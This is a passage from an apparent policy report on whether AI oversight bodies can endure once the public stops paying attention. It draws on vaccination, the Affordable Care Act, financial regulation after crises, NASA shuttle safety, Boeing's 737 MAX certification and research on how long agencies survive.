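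Mettler and Koch concluded that tax breaks and subsidies paid through private companies hide the government's role. The question's wording probably mattered too, since "government social program" sounds like welfare to some people. Among people who had used the same programs, the estimated chance of answering yes was 31% for extreme conservatives and 54% for extreme liberals.

The survey also doesn't show that people fail to defend hidden benefits. The political scientist Eric Patashnik said in a Niskanen Center interview that people don't want to lose their tax breaks. A homeowner who has never thought of the mortgage deduction as government help will still notice a bigger tax bill.

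AI oversight has a worse problem, because it usually fails the first condition. When a safety test prevents a cyberattack, the people it protected don't notice anything. Patashnik similarly argued that public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease struggle to attract a broad coalition, even when they do a lot of good.

Telling people about a protection might help a little. The Scholars Strategy Network's *Why Americans Can't See Government* cites experiments in which small amounts of information helped citizens decide which programs matched their needs and values. But those programs paid for something specific, while an AI institute would have to tell people about harm they might otherwise have suffered.

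### What happened when measles became rare

Vaccination is the clearest case of a protection that makes people forget why they need it. Before the first measles vaccine in 1963, the United States recorded hundreds of thousands of cases a year. By 2000 there were fewer than 1,000, and health officials declared that measles no longer spread continuously in the country. *Risk of disease and willingness to vaccinate in the United States* describes how this success weakens the incentive to vaccinate. A parent who has never seen measles sees little reason to go to the trouble of an appointment or to look past a frightening story about side effects.

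Parents do respond when a disease comes back. Oster (2016), in *Does Disease Cause Vaccination?*, found that a large whooping cough outbreak in a US county could reduce the share of unvaccinated children by 1.2 percentage points, or 28%. The outbreaks did not mean a higher risk in later years, so parents were apparently reacting to news of cases nearby. In the published version, Oster concluded that the best explanation was a model in which people are shortsighted and irrational.

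Measles vaccinations in New Mexico rose by 55% during an outbreak in 2025, according to the CDC's *Measles Outbreak* report. But the state was also running a publicity campaign and making the vaccine easier to get, so fear of the disease was not the only cause.

Parkinson (2026), in *Measles Update*, reported 6,943 confirmed US measles cases by December 3, 2026, about three times the 2,289 in all of 2025. The CDC listed 12 deaths, while state health departments counted at least 15. In November, the Pan American Health Organization announced that the United States had lost its measles elimination status (*PAHO urges countries to step up efforts to stop measles outbreaks*).

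The share of kindergartners with their measles shots fell from 95.2% in the 2019–2020 school year to 92.4% six years later, according to Parkinson. The share without full protection therefore rose by more than half, from 4.8% to 7.6%. Unvaccinated children tend to live near one another, which makes outbreaks more likely than would be expected from the national average.

Complacency doesn't explain the timing very well. Measles had been rare for about twenty years before the national rate began this decline. Distrust and politics fit better:

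- **Distrust.** In 1998, the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published a paper suggesting a link between the measles vaccine and autism. Other researchers discredited the link and the journal retracted the paper, as *MMR Vaccine Attitude and Uptake Research in the United Kingdom* recounts. Vaccination of two-year-olds in England fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04, then recovered over the next decade.
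- **Politics.** In the typical US county, the share of children with a non-medical exemption from school vaccine rules rose from 0.6% in 2010–2011 to 3.1% in 2023–2024. The rise sped up after 2021, when COVID-19 vaccines had become a partisan issue. Gounder, in *Measles at Home, Retreat Abroad*, took these figures from a research letter in JAMA. Early in 2026, a senior CDC official called losing elimination status the "cost of doing business" and stressed personal freedom, according to CIDRAP's *US measles cases soar to 588 so far this year* (2026).

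Complacency probably still matters, because a rumor about a vaccine has more effect when hardly anyone remembers the disease. Some complacency was visible before the pandemic. *Vaccine confidence* reports that the share of parents refusing some vaccines almost doubled between 2006 and 2013, and that fear of whooping cough faded in many countries once most children were vaccinated.

The two decades of high coverage are encouraging for AI oversight. Every US state required measles vaccination for school, so most parents complied whether or not they feared measles. A legal duty to test AI models could also survive a long period in which nobody worries about them. It would be less vulnerable to individual doubts, because only a few developers have to comply, whereas vaccination needs millions of families to act. The danger is that few people would remember what the duty was for if a partisan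 fight or a false story threatened it.

### Can people feel the loss of a disaster that didn't happen?

People react strongly to losing what they already have. In experiments published in 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to half of their participants. The owners typically wanted about twice as much money to give up a mug as the others would pay for one.

The fight over the Affordable Care Act in 2017 was a much larger example. The 2010 law had extended health insurance to about 20 million people, but it was unpopular for years and Republicans had repeatedly promised to repeal it. Repeal became a real threat when they won the presidency and both houses of Congress. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the House's repeal bill would leave 23 million more people uninsured by 2026. Gallup found that approval of the law rose from 42% in November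 2016 to 55% the following April. In July, three Republican senators joined every Democrat to defeat the last repeal bill of the summer, 51 to 49.

Public opinion was only one of the things that saved the law. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that its expansion of Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, also helped. Millions of patients depended on Medicaid money, and so did hospitals, insurers and state governments.

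Congress did remove some parts of the law. It ended the tax penalty for going without insurance, repealed a tax on expensive health plans, and abolished a board meant to limit Medicare spending, to which no president had ever appointed a member. Economists considered some of these measures the most important for controlling costs, which would have benefited almost everyone a little. But hardly anyone would have felt a loss when they disappeared.

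AI oversight is more like the board than like Medicaid. If a legislature halved the budget of an AI testing institute, everyone's risk might rise slightly, but nobody could list the people who would be worse off. People also judge a loss against what they consider normal, such as a year without an AI disaster, so they would have to imagine the danger to feel that they had lost protection.

People do sometimes defend a protection they no longer notice. In 1995, House Republicans attached 17 restrictions on the Environmental Protection Agency to a spending bill. Moderate Republicans joined Democrats in opposing them, and most of the restrictions never became law. Like AI oversight, the agency mainly prevented harm, but many Americans could remember smog and filthy rivers, so they had some idea of what weaker rules might bring back. Nobody has a comparable memory of an AI catastrophe. Published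 reports of near misses could partly substitute for one, especially if they described what a dangerous model had done.

Fear of loss can also destroy a protection. In 1988, Congress expanded Medicare's coverage, including for drug costs, and charged better-off elderly people up to $800 a year to help pay for it. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone on Medicare would owe the full $800. Patashnik and Zelizer report that support collapsed even among poorer people who stood to gain the most, and Congress repealed the law about a year later. Opponents of AI testing could try the same tactic by telling people that a rule would take away their chatbot. About half of Americans use one, so they could picture that loss much more easily than the danger the rule addressed.

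### Reforms that lasted without a popular movement

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) examines what happens to reforms that help the general public but hurt organized interests. Three of its six cases are especially useful for thinking about AI.

**Airline deregulation** survived because the industry changed. The 1978 law set an end date for the Civil Aeronautics Board, so airlines lost the agency that had protected them. According to Kelman's summary in *How to sustain reforms*, competition then bankrupted the carriers that had gained most from regulation. New airlines appeared, and carriers invested in route networks designed for an open market. Anyone who wanted to restore regulation would have had trouble finding a large airline still built for it.

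Emissions trading began with the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. Power companies needed an allowance for every ton of sulfur dioxide they released, and they could sell unused allowances. Some companies installed equipment to clean their smoke, some switched to cleaner coal, and many saved allowances for later. These companies then had a reason to oppose repeal, because it would have let dirtier rivals avoid the same expense and made their saved allowances worthless.

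The trading program was still working when Patashnik's book appeared, but by 2012 court rulings and newer pollution rules had left the allowances almost worthless. Emissions kept falling, so the public lost little. But companies that had saved allowances learned that the government could wipe out the value of an asset it had created, even while tightening the rules.

The 1986 tax reform gradually eroded. It lowered tax rates and closed many special tax breaks but did not change how tax law was written, so the same committees could add new breaks and the same lobbyists could ask for them. George H. W. Bush had been vice president when the reform passed, yet as president he pushed for new corporate tax breaks. Companies had made few investments that depended on a simple tax code, and each company could gain from a new break.

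Patashnik's other cases include reforms from the 1990s that gave US officials more freedom in buying goods and services. The reforms attracted some new supporters, such as technology companies that had not sold to the government before, but the old interest groups remained and Congress still focused on scandals. Kelman, who had helped lead the reforms, agreed with Patashnik's mixed verdict. He also cites Patashnik's term "smothering" for cases where a reform remains formally in place but later policies defeat its purpose.

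Six cases can't establish a general rule. The airline case also fits AI awkwardly, because deregulation succeeded by getting rid of an agency and AI oversight needs one to keep working. Emissions trading is closer, because companies had to keep measuring their pollution and the government had to keep checking.

A policy can also mobilize opposition. In *Countermobilization* (2023), Patashnik argued that policies provoke a backlash when they impose losses, go too far, or threaten arrangements that people are attached to. The passage of the Affordable Care Act helped mobilize the campaign for repeal, and the repeal attempt then mobilized people who wanted to keep the law.

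AI rules have mobilized opponents first. The super PAC network Leading the Future launched when California and New York were considering or had just passed their main AI safety bills. Opponents had therefore organized before any of those laws took effect, and years before the laws could have built up supporters.

### Who could gain a stake in AI oversight?

Patashnik and Zelizer think reforms with diffuse benefits usually survive in one of two ways. Either the reform changes institutions to favor the common interest, or it provides substantial income to businesses, which then want to protect that income. For AI, outside auditors are the obvious candidates to earn it.

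In the invented example used earlier, a testing rule cost five AI companies a total of $1 billion a year. Suppose $200 million of that went to outside auditors, who kept 15% of it, or $30 million, as profit. A $5 million campaign that reduced the chance of repeal by ten percentage points would be worth $3 million a year to the auditors and pay for itself in less than two years. The AI companies would still have far more at stake, since a ten-point change in the chance of repeal would be worth $100 million a year to them. But the auditors, unlike the public, would have enough to gain to hire a lobbyist.

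Accounting offers a precedent. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which gave accounting firms a lot of new work checking companies' internal controls. The law is still in force, although in 2010 Congress permanently exempted smaller companies from part of that checking. The firms' interest in the law probably helped it last, but it is hard to say how much.

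Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from auditing the company in 2000 and another $27 million from other work for it, so it had a lot to lose by being difficult. AI auditors might likewise defend the audit requirement while doing little to make audits demanding. They might also resist replacing an outdated test if they had trained all their staff to run it. Illinois's new audit duty could create enough regular business for auditors to start behaving this way.

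Insurers have good reason to care about results, because they pay when something goes wrong. In 1894, fire insurers helped start Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical products. An insurer covering AI developers could demand tests before selling a policy and might lobby to make those tests compulsory.

Insurers care about the losses they would have to pay for. They would probably want good evidence about data leaks and faulty advice, which may produce many claims. They have much less reason to study a catastrophe that would exceed the limit of every policy or bankrupt the insurer. They can also exclude AI from their policies, which removes their stake.

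Security firms could sell tests, monitoring and protection for model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. Their customers would notice an attack, so the firms' stake in oversight may be easier to sustain than one based on more distant dangers. But these firms would gain from exaggerating threats and from steering rules toward problems their products address. A law shaped mostly by them might protect models well from theft but do little about a model that deceives its developer.

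Developers that already comply with a rule may be its most powerful potential defenders. A company that has built a testing team and secure facilities can't recover all that money if the rule is repealed, and it may not want competitors to avoid the same expense. Business customers could add to the pressure by writing audit requirements into their contracts. But a compliant developer would mainly want to keep the rules it has already paid to meet. It might oppose a stricter test as firmly as repeal, or ask for requirements that match its own methods and are awkward for other developers.

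A law that gave several of these groups a stake would depend less on any one of them. For example, insurers might object to an easy audit that suited both auditors and developers. But all of them could still neglect a danger that none of them expected to lose money from, so public money would have to pay for at least some of the testing.

Such interests also take time to develop. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that a US government program has a 4% to 5% chance of ending or changing substantially in each of its first ten years. At 4.5% a year, the chance over the decade would be about 37%. The figure comes from spending programs, so it is only a rough guide to safety laws.

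Patashnik advised legislators to put short time limits only on programs whose beneficiaries will organize to renew them, such as dental care for the elderly. Programs with scattered beneficiaries should be as permanent as possible, or last at least ten years. By that reasoning, an AI testing law that expired after three years would come up for renewal before most auditors or insurers had much to lose.

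## How did oversight of banks, spacecraft and aircraft weaken in quiet years?

Oversight of American banks, space shuttles and airliners weakened during years without a major disaster, and each quiet period ended with a failure that investigators blamed partly on the overseers. Fading attention probably contributed in all three cases, but it was never the only cause. NASA was short of money, and the aviation regulator depended on a manufacturer that understood its own aircraft much better than the regulator did. Flying became far safer over the decades as manufacturers did more of their own checking, so letting a company check its own work isn't always dangerous.

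### The regulatory sine curve

In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, the Columbia law professor John Coffee (2018) described a "regulatory sine curve" that he thinks follows most major financial crises. An angry public forces through strict laws that the industry could normally block. Then public attention fades, and the industry gradually gets the laws loosened. Coffee draws on Olson's argument that small, organized groups beat large, scattered ones, and thinks a crisis suspends the smaller groups' advantage only briefly.

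Coffee traces the curve back to the South Sea Bubble of 1720, when shares in a British trading company soared and then collapsed. He describes the ban on joint-stock companies without a royal charter as a furious Parliament's reaction to the crash, but Parliament passed it in June 1720, a few months before the crash. Coffee also notes that the South Sea Company supported the ban to get rid of competitors, which is closer to Stigler's account, in which industries acquire regulation for their own benefit.

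The American laws that followed the 1929 crash fit the theory better. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 kept ordinary banks from underwriting securities. Regulators loosened this restriction during the 1980s, and Congress repealed it in 1999. The British ban lasted about a century, while the American one stayed largely intact for about fifty years. A theory that allows such different intervals is hard to prove wrong, because almost any law gets loosened eventually.

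The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the 2008 financial crisis, began to weaken within a few years. Coffee thinks it was unusually vulnerable because few people understood it. Much of the act dealt with systemic risk, the danger that one large bank's collapse will bring down others. Voters hated bailouts, but they didn't care how large a bank should be before it faced stricter rules. The industry could also argue that looser rules would make loans easier to get, which people of all political views like.

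### The pay rules that never arrived

Coffee's clearest example is bankers' pay. Citigroup lost $27.7 billion in 2008 and still paid $5.33 billion in bonuses. A banker who expected a huge bonus for closing a deal this year had little reason to care whether it went bad the next year. Dodd-Frank therefore required six federal agencies to write rules against pay that encouraged reckless risks.

The agencies published a draft in April 2011 but never adopted it. It let each large bank's board decide which traders could cause a serious loss, so a bank could largely choose who was covered. A 2016 version was tougher in some ways and would have made the largest banks hold back 60% of senior executives' incentive pay for four years. The agencies never adopted that version either, and the Trump administration shelved the project. Coffee points out in *Financial Bubbles, Crashes, and Reform* that the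 rules stalled under presidents of both parties. Some of the agencies proposed them again in 2024, without the Federal Reserve, but did not finish before the next change of administration.

This is strong evidence that a legal duty can go unfulfilled for years, but weaker evidence that fading public attention was the cause. The first draft was already weak five months before the Occupy Wall Street protests, when many people were still furious with bankers. Their anger apparently had little effect on a technical definition of who counted as a risk-taker. Coffee also gives little weight to the difficulty of getting six agencies to agree on one rule.

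### The 2018 law and Silicon Valley Bank

In May 2018, Congress raised the threshold for automatic stricter supervision of banks from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could still apply stricter standards to banks above $100 billion. Coffee conceded that $50 billion had probably been too low, but he thought $250 billion might be too high. He pointed out that Countrywide, the largest subprime mortgage lender before the 2008 crisis, had been in the range Congress was now exempting.

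Silicon Valley Bank grew into the same range, from just over $50 billion in assets at the start of 2018 to about $210 billion at the end of 2022. Its chief executive had asked Congress in 2015 to raise the threshold, arguing that banks like his posed little risk. About 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. The bank had also bought a lot of long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On March 8, 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and regulators closed the bank two days later.

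In April, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision of Silicon Valley Bank. It blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that its supervisors had underestimated the bank's problems as it grew and had then failed to make it fix the ones they identified. The Federal Reserve had issued 54 findings against the bank since 2019, and 31 were still open when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks.

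The review's most disputed conclusion was that the Federal Reserve's response to the 2018 law, together with a change in supervisory policy, had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticizing one, though no formal policy required this. bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, called these the review's most interesting conclusions but also its "most nebulous". A change in an agency's habits can matter a great deal but leaves outsiders very little written evidence to check.

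The Federal Reserve's inspector general gave the law a smaller role, according to *Silicon Valley Bank failure*, an analysis by Davis Polk, a law firm that advises large banks. On this account, the law reduced scrutiny only while the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. Examiners' hours on the bank fell from 2018 to 2020 even though it was growing quickly. Some examiners came from teams that supervised smaller banks and missed weaknesses as a result. The inspector general did not blame a less assertive culture. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* likewise raised the possibility that supervisors already had enough legal authority and used it poorly.

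It is unclear whether the old rules would have saved the bank. The review estimated that the bank would have fallen short of the stricter requirement for cash and easily sold assets. But the Federal Reserve's stress tests at the time assumed interest rates would fall in a crisis, so they would probably have missed the main danger. The two official accounts agree that supervisors were too slow. Even the one less critical of the 2018 law finds that examiners paid less attention to a fast-growing bank after Congress passed the law.

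### The next loosening came quickly

The failure caused new alarm but had little lasting effect on the rules. In July 2023, regulators proposed higher capital requirements for banks above $100 billion. Banks campaigned hard against the plan, and the regulators abandoned that version. In October 2025, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision since June, told staff that the supervision division would shrink by about 30% by the end of 2026.

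Bowman also wanted a different account of what had gone wrong at Silicon Valley Bank. In 2026 she announced the first results of an independent review she had called for in 2023 (Bowman, 2026, *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*). She thought they supported her plan for new reporting practices among supervisors (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*). In October 2026 she divided bank supervision into five regions with one leader each, and she planned to raise the bank sizes at which tougher standards begin (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). By the end of November she had told Congress that supervisors had failed to deal with the bank's weaknesses and that the restructuring took account of this (EconoTimes, 2026, *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*).

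Some of this could be a correction, since the inspector general also thought examiners had concentrated too much on the bank's procedures and too little on whether it could survive a rise in interest rates. A fixed dollar threshold also gets stricter as prices rise. Consumer prices have gone up by roughly a third since 2018, so raising a $250 billion threshold to about $330 billion would only keep pace with inflation. A much larger increase would exempt banks that Congress chose to cover in 2018.

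Coffee argued in 2018 that Europe had been slower than the United States both to pass financial reforms and to undo them, because no single party can take control of the European Union the way one can take control of Congress. A lobbyist who wins over the French or German government still has to win over Brussels. But he acknowledged that Europe might be following the same path as the United States, only later, and subsequent events give that some support. The EU has twice postponed its new rules on banks' trading risks, partly because the United States hadn't adopted its own, and in 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the rules on securitization, the business of packaging loans for sale to investors.

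### Should laws made in a crisis expire?

In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, the Yale law professor Roberta Romano sees the same pattern as Coffee but draws nearly the opposite lesson. She thinks laws passed in a crisis are usually bad and last too long.

In a crisis, legislators who want to be reelected have to act before anyone knows what went wrong, so they adopt proposals that people were already promoting for other reasons. For example, Congress copied the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's checks on internal controls from a 1991 banking law without considering what they would cost small companies, and exempted the smallest ones only eight years later.

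Romano also thinks Congress hands difficult questions to agencies partly to avoid blame. If a rule fails, legislators can criticize the agency that wrote it. Dodd-Frank called for about 400 new rules. Four years later, agencies had missed 45% of the law's deadlines, according to *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass* in The Regulatory Review. The article attributes the delay to the law's political origins and disputes that banks had captured the process.

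More time and expertise would not fully solve the problem. Central bankers spent years negotiating the Basel accords on how much capital banks must hold. Those rules favored mortgage assets and government debt, which encouraged banks around the world to buy large amounts of the assets that then lost value. Romano expects any regulator to make mistakes because finance changes so quickly and reacts so much to the rules themselves.

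She proposes that these laws expire after about five or six years unless Congress renews them. Independent experts would review each law against criteria written into it, such as whether it had made banks safer and how it had affected the cost of credit. A fee on the industry could pay for their work. If the congressional committees failed to act on the experts' recommendation, it would automatically go to a vote of the full House and Senate.

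Coffee objects that a renewal vote favors the banks, because they are still paying attention when a law comes up for review and the public has moved on. He also thinks that regulators and Congress usually fix the worst mistakes without one. Romano replies that banks would face organized opponents, including unions, public pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers, and that companies are often divided. She also finds his position inconsistent, because if the industry controls the agencies, he shouldn't rely on them to correct bad rules fairly. She adds that a public review in Congress would be harder for the industry to control than technical rulemaking.

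Romano is persuasive on that last point. But Coffee answered her claim about organized opponents in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*. Unions and pension funds do fight banks over fraud and shareholders' rights, but they may side with the industry on systemic risk, because limiting that risk can mean less lending and fewer jobs. AI safety may have the same problem.

The choice between a permanent law and one that expires also determines who benefits when Congress does nothing. Suppose that in a quiet year Congress has a one-in-five chance of passing any bill on a subject, whatever the bill would do. A permanent law then has at least an 80% chance of surviving the year, while a law due to expire that year has at most a 20% chance. Romano's automatic vote would be an improvement because it would guarantee that Congress considered renewal, but it wouldn't guarantee a majority in favor.

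Experience with sunset clauses doesn't settle the dispute. By Romano's account, 35 states adopted sunset reviews of their agencies in the late 1970s. The reviews improved some agencies and closed some minor ones, but they took so much time and money that several states gave them up. Congress created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission in 1974 with an expiry date and renewed it repeatedly. When its authorization ran out in 2013, Congress kept funding it anyway. So an expiry date doesn't always end an agency or lead to a serious review. Kysar argued in *Lasting Legislation* (2011) that temporary laws lack the benefits their supporters expect and harm the political process, partly because each renewal gives interest groups another chance to extract favors.

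### NASA between Challenger and Columbia

Oversight of the space shuttle could weaken without lobbying from an outside industry, because NASA both flew the shuttle and decided whether it was safe to fly. Its safety staff therefore had to stand up to colleagues trying to keep to a launch schedule.

The shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. A seal in one of its booster rockets had failed in cold weather. The presidential commission investigating the accident called one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program" because NASA's safety staff had played so little part in the decision to launch. The commission recommended a safety office independent of the flight programs, with direct authority across the agency.

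NASA created a safety office in 1986, after the commission that investigated the Challenger accident recommended one. But the board that investigated the loss of Columbia concluded in 2003 that NASA had not done what the commission intended. The head of the office had no direct authority over safety work at NASA's centers, and the safety staff there were still funded by the programs they were supposed to check.

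The shuttle program also shrank during the quiet years. The Columbia board reported that it lost about 40% of its purchasing power over roughly a decade. Its workforce, including contractors, fell from about 30,000 in 1993 to about 17,500 in 2002. In 1995, an outside panel described the shuttle as mature and reliable and advised NASA to hand most shuttle operations to a single contractor. NASA did so the following year, and its own staff then inspected less of the work and relied more on the contractor's data.

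A wiring fault during a 1999 shuttle launch led to a review, whose members warned about the staff cuts, and NASA began hiring again. In April 2002, Richard Blomberg, who had recently chaired NASA's outside safety panel, told Congress that he had never been as worried about the shuttle's safety, though he meant later flights, not the next one. The panel could advise NASA, but it couldn't stop a launch or restore a budget.

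When Columbia launched on January 16, 2003, a piece of foam came off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Foam had struck shuttles many times without causing a disaster, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers didn't pursue the requests. The shuttle broke up on its way home on February 1, killing its crew of seven. The accident investigation board found that safety staff had attended the important meetings but contributed little.

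The shuttle completed 87 flights safely between the two accidents, which made it look more reliable than it was. Over the whole program, which ended in 2011, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68. If that was the true risk on every flight, the chance of 87 straight flights without an accident was still 27%. The long run of success was therefore weak evidence that NASA could afford to cut back on safety.

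### Boeing's checks on its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough staff to check every part of every new aircraft. For decades it appointed individual engineers, many of them manufacturers' employees, to do some of the checking. Under a system it adopted in 2005, a manufacturer could choose those engineers itself, and they reported to the company's managers. Boeing's unit under this system grew to about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen.

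Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new Airbus. Its MCAS software could automatically push the plane's nose down, and a single faulty sensor could trigger it. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development without making sure that the relevant FAA officials understood the change. It also had a commercial reason to present the MAX as very similar to older 737s, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if pilots needed simulator training. In a 2016 Boeing survey obtained by congressional investigators, 39% of respondents who did checks for the FAA reported undue pressure. The FAA delegated more of the work as the project went on, and certified the aircraft in March 2017.

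Congress then expanded delegation. The Senate passed the bill by 93 votes to 6, and President Trump signed it on October 5, 2018. The law required the FAA to let approved manufacturers use their full delegated authority unless the agency had a safety or public-interest reason to limit it. The New York Times later reported that Boeing had lobbied for the changes and that the FAA had objected to some of them. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people.

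The new law can't have caused a fault in an aircraft that the FAA had certified 19 months earlier. But it shows that just before the crash, hardly anyone in either party in Congress considered delegation dangerous.

The FAA's decision to let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software is harder to excuse. In December 2018, the agency's own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On March 10, 2019, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The United States grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had acted.

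In December 2020, Congress tightened the system again. The new law required the FAA to approve each engineer a company picks for this work and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them. It also stopped the FAA from delegating checks on critical new features until its own staff had examined the assumptions about how pilots would react.

One part of that law lasted only two years in its original form. It barred the FAA from certifying a new airliner after December 2022 unless the plane had a modern system for alerting the crew to problems. Boeing was going to miss the deadline with the last two versions of the MAX, so Congress exempted them that month, on condition that Boeing add other safety features. The exemption fits Coffee's pattern, but there was a serious argument for it, since pilots who switch between versions of the MAX might be safer if the cockpits are alike.

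Delegation also has a much better record than the MAX alone suggests. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, calculated that airlines worldwide had one passenger death for every 350,000 boardings from 1968 to 1977, and one for every 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022. The risk fell by a factor of nearly 40, even though the later period includes both MAX crashes. The FAA was delegating work to manufacturers' engineers throughout, and European regulators also let approved companies do much of their own checking. Better engines, cockpit warning systems, pilot training and independent accident investigation probably account for most of the improvement, but delegation didn't prevent it and may have helped by freeing FAA staff to focus on the riskiest parts of a design.

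### Was fading attention the cause?

Each case has at least one strong rival explanation.

| Rival cause | Banks | Space shuttle | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget pressure | Weak: the Federal Reserve doesn't depend on Congress for its budget | Strong: spending fell while the shuttle kept flying | Moderate: the FAA was short of specialist engineers |
| Ideology | Strong: new officials wanted lighter supervision | Moderate: contracting out was popular in the 1990s | Weak: nearly everyone in Congress voted for the 2018 law |
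| Technical complexity | Moderate: examiners missed some problems but had identified many others | Weak: engineers already knew about the foam | Strong: few FAA staff understood how MCAS had changed |

James argued in *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation* that regulators' beliefs mattered most in bank oversight. Officials who thought markets were unstable wrote strict rules after 2008. From 2017, their successors had more confidence in markets and relaxed the rules, helped by lower public interest and a change of government. James also found that systemic-risk policy for asset managers, the firms that run investment funds, became stricter from 2015. Coffee's argument does not easily explain this, because the public had presumably lost interest in asset managers by then too.

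In *Why Financial Regulation Keeps Falling Short*, Awrey and Judge accept that memories of a crisis fade, but they emphasize complexity. Financial firms keep moving business to places the rules don't reach, so the rules gradually cover less of what firms do. Awrey and Judge also report that the British rulebook for banks grew from about 400,000 words in 2007 to more than 720,000 in 2017, so the quiet years didn't bring deregulation everywhere. According to *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021), major financial laws have followed close elections, mergers and a pandemic as well as crises, which weakens Coffee and Romano's shared assumption that crises produce such laws.

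These causes are hard to separate from public attention. A president can more easily appoint a lenient regulator, and Congress can more easily cut a safety budget, when few voters are following the subject. We can't tell from these three cases how much difference that made. The cases are also famous because they ended badly. If an agency lost half its inspectors and no accident followed, there would be no major investigation to read, so a collection of disasters will make weakened oversight look more dangerous than it usually is.

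The investigations give good evidence about what the overseers knew. Bank examiners had 31 unresolved warnings, NASA engineers wanted pictures of the wing, and FAA analysts had estimated the number of future crashes. More public attention would have helped only if it had given those people the power to make someone act.

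## Which ways of funding and placing an overseer have kept it alive?

American agencies that the White House couldn't easily control have usually lasted longer than others, and a secure income seems to help. But a design that protects an agency from one opponent can leave it vulnerable to another. In 1995, Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment by leaving it out of the budget. In 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which has a guaranteed income, almost shut down because its acting head refused to ask for the money.

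### How long do agencies last?

Political scientists used to think that government agencies hardly ever closed. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) seemed to confirm this. He listed the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 and found that about 85% of them still existed in 1973. But he compared only those two years, so he missed every agency created and closed between them. He also left out agencies outside the departments.

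*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) followed 426 agencies created from 1946 onward. By the end of 1997, 251 of them, or 59%, had ended (the paper's abstract gives 62%). An agency's risk of closing was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when it began. The risk was also about twice as high when one party controlled both the White House and Congress, because the agency was less likely to have a defender in either.

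Closing an agency seldom stopped its work. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, a new board in the Department of Transportation took over its remaining duties, and Lewis counted this as a termination. His figures therefore measure how long an agency keeps its organizational form, and the government can keep doing the agency's work for much longer.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004) report in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that agencies were most likely to close about five years after they started work. They think politicians learn about an agency mainly from its occasional failures, and so need a few years to decide that it isn't worth keeping. Agencies were less likely to close when the government had a large deficit, possibly because closing one costs money at first. If AI institutes follow the same pattern, those founded in late 2023 will be most at risk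 of closing around 2028.

### Does insulation lengthen an agency's life?

Most US agencies need the White House budget office to approve their budget request before Congress sees it. Congress has exempted some agencies from this review and protected others by giving their leaders fixed terms. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, estimated how much such protections helped agencies survive, after adjusting for agency size, type of work and whether the agency was meant to be temporary. An agency exempt from budget review had about a 60% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 20% for other agencies.

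His published estimates also imply how much each feature changes an agency's typical lifetime if everything else stays the same:

| Feature | Typical lifetime multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Exempt from White House budget review | 4.1 |
| Limit on how many leaders can come from one party | 3.2 |
| Created by a law instead of by executive action | 1.6 |
| Leaders with fixed terms | 1.5 |
| Run by a board or commission instead of one person | 0.5 |

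Having a board alone seems to make an agency less likely to survive, perhaps because boards have a reputation for being slow. But an agency run by a board whose members have fixed terms and come from both parties would last about 2.5 times as long as an agency with none of these features.

Lewis thinks insulated agencies last because they stay close to what Congress wants. The political center of Congress moves slowly, while a new president can redirect an ordinary agency within months and make enemies for it.

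The estimates probably exaggerate how much design helps an agency survive. Lewis didn't know when each agency gained its exemption from budget review, and some got it after they were created. An agency that survives for decades has more time to obtain one, so long life may explain some of the exemptions. He also had no direct measure of each agency's outside support, and Congress may insulate the agencies that powerful groups already want to keep. The estimated effect of fixed terms could be due to chance. Fixed terms may also offer less protection now than in the period he studied. In 2025, President Trump fired members of several commissions before their terms ended, and the Supreme Court let those dismissals take effect while the lawsuits continued.

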